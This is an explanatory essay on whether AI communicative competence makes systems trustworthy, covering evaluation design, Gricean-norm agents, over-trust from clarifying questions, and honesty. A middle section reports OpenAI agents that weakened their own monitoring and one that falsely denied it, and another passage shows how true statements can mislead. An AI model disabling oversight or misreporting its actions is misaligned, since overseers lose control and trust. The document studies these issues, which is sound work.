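A program that checks the result avoids these biases, but it may check the wrong thing. The customer service benchmark compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues point out that a single pass-or-fail result can't distinguish an agent that failed from one that correctly refused a request against company policy. They also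 acknowledge that other researchers have found errors in the benchmark.

People can misjudge whether an agent has succeeded. A customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent booked the wrong date. Similarly, people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted recommendations that broke a stated requirement. The database check and the customer's opinion measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

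### Designing a sound test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant understands people who ask it to arrange a trip. Before the conversation, each participant could write down what they want, including anything they might not think to mention, and which mistakes would matter, without showing this to the assistant. Afterwards, the developer could compare the booking with what the participant wrote, and separately ask how satisfied they were and how much effort the conversation took. The developer would count a wrong booking as a misunderstanding even if the participant was satisfied with it.

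The available trips should include near misses, such as the right train on the wrong day, because an assistant that understands only the destination can still choose correctly among very different trips. To test whether the assistant is listening, the developer could change one detail of a request and check that the booking changes to match. Some requests should contain an obvious error that the assistant should question, such as a return date before the departure date.

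The participants should be people the assistant has never dealt with, and they should vary in dialect and in how much they say at the start. If the developer claims that the assistant learns a person's habits over time, the test needs a control like Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, such as giving the assistant the history of a different traveller with similar requests. If it does just as well, it hasn't learned anything specific to the person. If other agents will make some of the bookings, they should come from different developers and be able to replace one another partway through, because two agents with opposite codes can appear successful together, and the problem only shows when a third joins.

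Testing everything with people would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The developer should report whether the assistants' ranking stays the same. Conversations used to make the simulated users more realistic shouldn't also be used to evaluate them. Model judges could answer narrow questions, such as whether the assistant confirmed the date before paying, while people check a sample of the verdicts.

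## Whether better communication makes an AI system more trustworthy

An assistant could pass every test of understanding and still be untrustworthy. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust a system that lacks it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) makes a similar distinction between subjective and objective reasons for trust. A con artist's victim has subjective reasons, because everything the con artist has done so far looks helpful. Objective reasons are those that a well-meaning bystander who knew all the facts would consider, and that bystander would warn the victim.

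The case for communicative competence is about trustworthiness. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some unwanted behaviour occurs because a system misreads what people intend.
2. Communicative competence reduces misreading.
3. So communicative competence makes a system's behaviour more human-compatible.

The argument that better communication makes an AI system more trustworthy needs a further assumption, that better communication skills don't cause more harm elsewhere than they prevent by reducing misreadings. Suppose 30 of every 100 unwanted actions come from misreading, and better communication prevents half of them, so the total falls to 85. If the same skills also lead to 20 new unwanted actions of another kind, such as deception, the total rises to 105.

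### How much unwanted behaviour comes from misreading

The first premise holds for some unwanted behaviour. For example, an assistant that emails the wrong Tom has misunderstood its user. It is much harder to say how many of the more worrying cases also come from misunderstanding.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two OpenAI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely told its user that it hadn't. OpenAI said in October that it had no "satisfying explanation", so misreading the instructions is only one hypothesis. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had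 said that models that work on a problem for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, a cause that doesn't require any misunderstanding.

The agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they hadn't overlooked them. They may still have misjudged how far their instructions extended. The false denial fits this explanation less well, though an agent can also be wrong about what it has done. OpenAI could test the hypothesis by repeating the tasks with a plain statement that the instructions don't cover monitoring. If the agents still weakened monitoring, misreading would not be the cause. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on their negotiating agents and found that full information removed the misjudgements but not the broken agreements.

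### What good conversation requires

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) made an early case for treating conversation as part of alignment. Developers had mostly tried to remove particular harms, such as stereotypes and false statements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this doesn't establish what a good contribution to a conversation would be. They start from Grice's maxims and add that the right standard depends on the kind of utterance. People can judge "It's raining" by checking the weather, but advice needs a different standard. If a medical app tells someone to seek therapy immediately, the advice succeeds when the person follows it, but it is valuable only if it serves an end the person has reason to pursue. An assistant can therefore be very effective at getting people to follow advice they shouldn't take.

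The standard also depends on the purpose of the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with AI* (2022), a short summary of their paper, gives three examples. An assistant for scientists should state only what the evidence supports, or say how confident it is. An assistant that moderates a public debate should put tolerance and civility first, and one that helps write stories may make things up.

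Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, turn this general idea into eleven criteria. A conversationally aligned system should:

- interpret words such as "here" and "tall" in context
- keep track of common ground
- keep track of the moves that each partner has made
- follow the question under discussion
- absorb corrections without making people repeat themselves
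- infer implied meanings
- balance ethical rules against successful communication
- avoid mixing up audiences and their norms
- notice when a conversation has gone wrong and help to repair it
- let people ask how it understands the situation
- remember earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

They then examine four features of how developers build assistants:

| Design feature | Advantage | Problem |
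|---|---|---|
| Limited context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) | Lower cost | The model loses early details, such as who "he" refers to |
| Larger windows and stored memory | Details remain available | The model may answer a question about a bill with steps for fixing a software fault discussed earlier |
| Prompts | A person can set the topic, the audience and the assistant's role | The person has to spell out context that two people would work out together |
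| Fixed persona from training | Consistent values and tone | The model may be formal or cautious when the situation calls for something else |

The first two rows create a dilemma, because a model that remembers too little loses track of the conversation and one that remembers too much confuses separate conversations. Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare this confusion to context collapse on social media, where friends, family and colleagues all read the same post. They suspect current designs cannot overcome such limitations, but admit they may be wrong. Their argument rests on linguistic theory and invented examples, and at least one claim is too strong. They wrote that nobody could persuade a model to be sarcastic without circumventing its safeguards, but many assistants would already be sarcastic on request.

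They also argue that poor communication is a safety problem, because it causes misunderstandings and erodes trust. Misunderstandings make a system less trustworthy, so it is sensible to lose trust in a system that often misunderstands. The criterion that helps most with trustworthiness is letting people ask how the system understands the situation. Someone who asks "What do you think my goal is here?" can correct a wrong answer before the assistant acts on it. This works only if the answer matches what the assistant goes on to do, and the false denial at OpenAI shows that developers can't assume it will.

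One proposal, that models might suggest exceptions to their own norms, could make matters worse. Offering to be less formal in a casual chat is harmless, but an agent that is good at finding reasons in the context to relax a rule may also find reasons to relax rules about monitoring. Developers can allow the first kind of flexibility without the second by deciding in advance which rules no conversation can change.

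### An agent with Gricean norms

The most direct test of the second premise comes from Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*. In their game, a person wants to reach a gem behind locked doors and tells an agent, powered by GPT-4, which keys to fetch. The researchers turned Grice's maxims into checks on the person's instructions:

- Quantity: does the instruction contain enough detail?
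- Quality: is it possible to carry out?
- Relation: does it have anything to do with reaching a gem?
- Manner: does it have only one reading?

If an instruction failed a check, the agent either inferred what was missing or asked for clarification and offered options. A second version of the agent had the same game description, the same advice about common ground and people's intentions, and matching examples, but no norms.

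In one game, the person asked, "Can you pass me the red keys?" There were three red keys, and two red doors blocked the way to the gem. The agent with norms identified that the instruction didn't give a number, inferred that the person needed two keys, and fetched the nearest two, while the agent without norms fetched one.

Across 55 instructions, 35 of them unclear, the agent with norms chose the right actions 95.3% of the time and the other agent 74.7%. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 228 characters compared with 401. When it offered options, they were more often accurate (97.7% against 90.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant. It classified 52 of the instructions correctly and mistook the other three, which were clear, for incomplete ones.

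This is good evidence that the new prompt helped, but weaker evidence that Grice's norms were the reason. The agent with norms had to name and explain any fault in the instruction before responding, and this extra step might help regardless of what the checklist contained. Park and colleagues controlled for this in their training experiment, where a general instruction to consider implied meanings produced more than half of the gain. The agent without norms also made some mistakes that had little to do with communication. In one game, it misjudged the map and brought a key for a door that another door blocked. Only the first author scored the responses, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

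More importantly, the game gives the agent no motive except to help. The person wants a gem, and the agent is instructed to help them get it. The second premise holds up well within those limits, but the experiment can't show what a more competent agent would do if it had something to gain by ignoring the person.

### Understanding a wish and serving it

A system can understand what someone wants without being willing to act on it, just as a burglar can understand a family's holiday plans and use them to rob the house. Researchers often assume this willingness. Assistance games give the assistant and the person the same reward, and Grice's maxims describe partners who are already cooperating. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, concluded that the maxims are not enough for conversations between people and AI systems, and added two more, benevolence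 and transparency.

A defender of the argument can accept this and limit the conclusion to systems that are already disposed to help. The limited conclusion still applies to many failures, because a willing assistant that misunderstands will also do the wrong thing. But a developer then has to establish the disposition separately, and a good conversation is poor evidence of it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a woman, Melanie, who helps someone and speaks to them cooperatively for a long time so that she can later steal all their money. Each helpful act is a reason to distrust her when seen as part of her plan, but taken alone it gives the victim some reason to trust her, so anyone who rated her conversations one at a time would rate them highly.

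The skill of predicting what people will infer is also useful for misleading them. In another of their examples, from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Her answer misleads John only because she can predict that he will take it to mean no.

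The Rational Speech Act model shows how far a true statement can mislead. In the earlier example, one face has only glasses and the other has glasses and a hat. A speaker who knows that the right face is the one with the hat, but wants the listener to choose the other, can truthfully say "glasses". The inference that helped the listener before now makes them 75% sure of the wrong face. A listener who trusts the speaker to be more consistently helpful becomes even surer of it.

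Removing the skill wouldn't make a system safer, though. A speaker who can't predict what a listener will infer might say "glasses" in good faith and mislead them by accident. A system can use the skill to avoid false impressions or to create them, so its effect depends on what the system is trying to do. This undermines the original argument, which treated competence as an improvement whatever the system's aims. It also suggests that asking people what they concluded from an answer, and comparing that with what the system had reason to believe, is a better test of honesty than checking whether each sentence is true.

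### Feeling understood

Even a willing and honest assistant may get more trust than it deserves. The November 2026 experiment by Zheng and colleagues is useful here because the recommendations broke requirements equally often whether or not the assistant had first asked clarifying questions. What changed was how people felt and what they did:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
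| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People had some reason to feel understood. The assistant followed the preferences they gave in their answers, and the share of recommendations they asked to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But the assistant was no better at meeting the stated requirements, and missing one of those could make a recommendation useless. People who had answered questions rated the recommendations as only slightly more useful, a difference that could be due to chance.

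People told good recommendations from bad ones about as well with the questions as without them. They accepted more of both kinds when asked questions, but the gap in acceptance between sound and faulty recommendations was similar, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Whether this does harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, asking questions would lead them to accept about 13 or 14 more sound recommendations and one more faulty one for every 100 it made, which would be worthwhile for choosing earbuds but not for choosing a drug.

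A survey about trust could have missed the effect, because the two groups rated the assistant similarly on three standard trust questions even though one group relied on it more. Yet 81% of the people who had answered the assistant's questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt a particular decision was settled but did not think better of the assistant in general. This would also explain why they missed faults more often in the parts of a decision that a question had covered (60% against 43%).

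Even when people said afterwards that they had noticed a particular fault, they had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants label which requirements they have checked and which they have only assumed, and that developers add automatic checks to the parts of an answer that a clarifying question covered. The automatic checks improve the answers themselves, so they would help even people who don't read the labels.

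### Whether a language model can cooperate at all

All of this assumes that a language model can take part in a cooperative conversation. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current models can't, and that they therefore can't assert anything:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, which is a disposition to take a partner's goal in the conversation properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
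2. Current language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. That requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So current language models can't make assertions.

The second step is the least obvious, and Almotahari defends it by appealing to fairness. If you respect my goals in a joint project, you limit your options for my benefit, and I would be freeloading if I didn't respect yours. So we owe respect in return to any partner who has discursive respect. Almotahari holds that we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't have it.

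On the other side, philosophers Freiman and Miller point to airport announcements. Passengers learn that their flight is boarding whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, and they seem to learn it in the same way. Someone who finds "assertion" too strong a word for what the computer does can call it quasi-assertion. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge differently from human assertion.

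The dispute depends on what discursive respect involves. By the definition in the first step, a model that reliably adjusts its answers to a person's goal seems to come close to showing it. Someone who accepts this could instead reject the claim about fairness and say that we owe a return only to partners who give something up for us. Almotahari could answer that a system with nothing to give up isn't showing respect. The two sides may then agree about everything the model does and disagree only about whether to call it cooperation.

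The answer matters less than one might expect to a person deciding whether to rely on a model. Almotahari suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, which let us find out the time without telling us anything in the full sense. A clock can be accurate without respecting anyone's plans. If models are like clocks, people can rely on them as far as their record justifies.

Philosophers often reserve "trust" for something more than reliability. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example from Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in, they might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never made them a commitment. In this strict sense, people can trust or distrust only what it makes sense to treat as a person. The same limit applies to honesty, because Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an honest act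 as one that gives a partner objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in their joint activity. They take no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but they point out that a developer can't argue that a system is safe both because it is only a tool and because it is honest. They direct this criticism at Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without being an agent, and recommend that its defenders speak of reliability instead.

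### Honest in what role?

For systems that can be honest, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues equate honesty in speech with following Grice's cooperative principle. This requires more than saying what one believes. Suppose Norma has read the forecast and believes it won't rain, and Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. If she simply says "It won't rain", she reports her belief accurately, but she has reason to think Bob wouldn't risk his safety on it if he knew how fallible her evidence was. The same answer would be fine if Bob only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim called Consideration for cases like the hike.

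What cooperation requires also depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer in court can keep quiet about facts that would harm a client, as long as this doesn't mislead the court, but a friend who withheld facts when asked might be dishonest. A teacher who rejects evolution can honestly teach it in class, where the purpose is to convey what the evidence supports, but would be dishonest to claim to believe it when a friend asks for their own view. If someone asks whether their own death would reduce carbon emissions, the question may be an argument to examine in an ethics seminar, but a friend who asks it may be in danger.

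AI assistants have no settled role of this kind. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues note that Anthropic compares its model Claude to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor or a lawyer, while OpenAI describes an agentic tool. People use the same assistants for research, legal advice, therapy and company, sometimes within one conversation. This makes it unclear which standards of honesty apply, and a system trained to be honest may give a frank answer to a question that doesn't call for one. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also argue that honesty is not enough for alignment, since it would be wrong to answer honestly if a murderer asked where the intended victim was hiding.

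People also face uncertainty about roles. Those with a friend who is a doctor can usually signal whether they want sympathy or a diagnosis. Misunderstandings happen, but people can still be honest despite them. It helps if the friend can work out what a question is for, or ask, and an assistant needs the same ability. Honesty therefore requires communicative competence, though a competent speaker can still choose to deceive.

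Developers can also give people a way to notice the mismatch. An assistant asked about a drug's maximum dose could say that it is giving the figure for a healthy adult, as a textbook would, and ask whether the person plans to take the drug. The person then knows how the assistant has interpreted the question. The experiment with clarifying questions suggests that they might also be less likely to check the figure, so the assistant still has to get it right.
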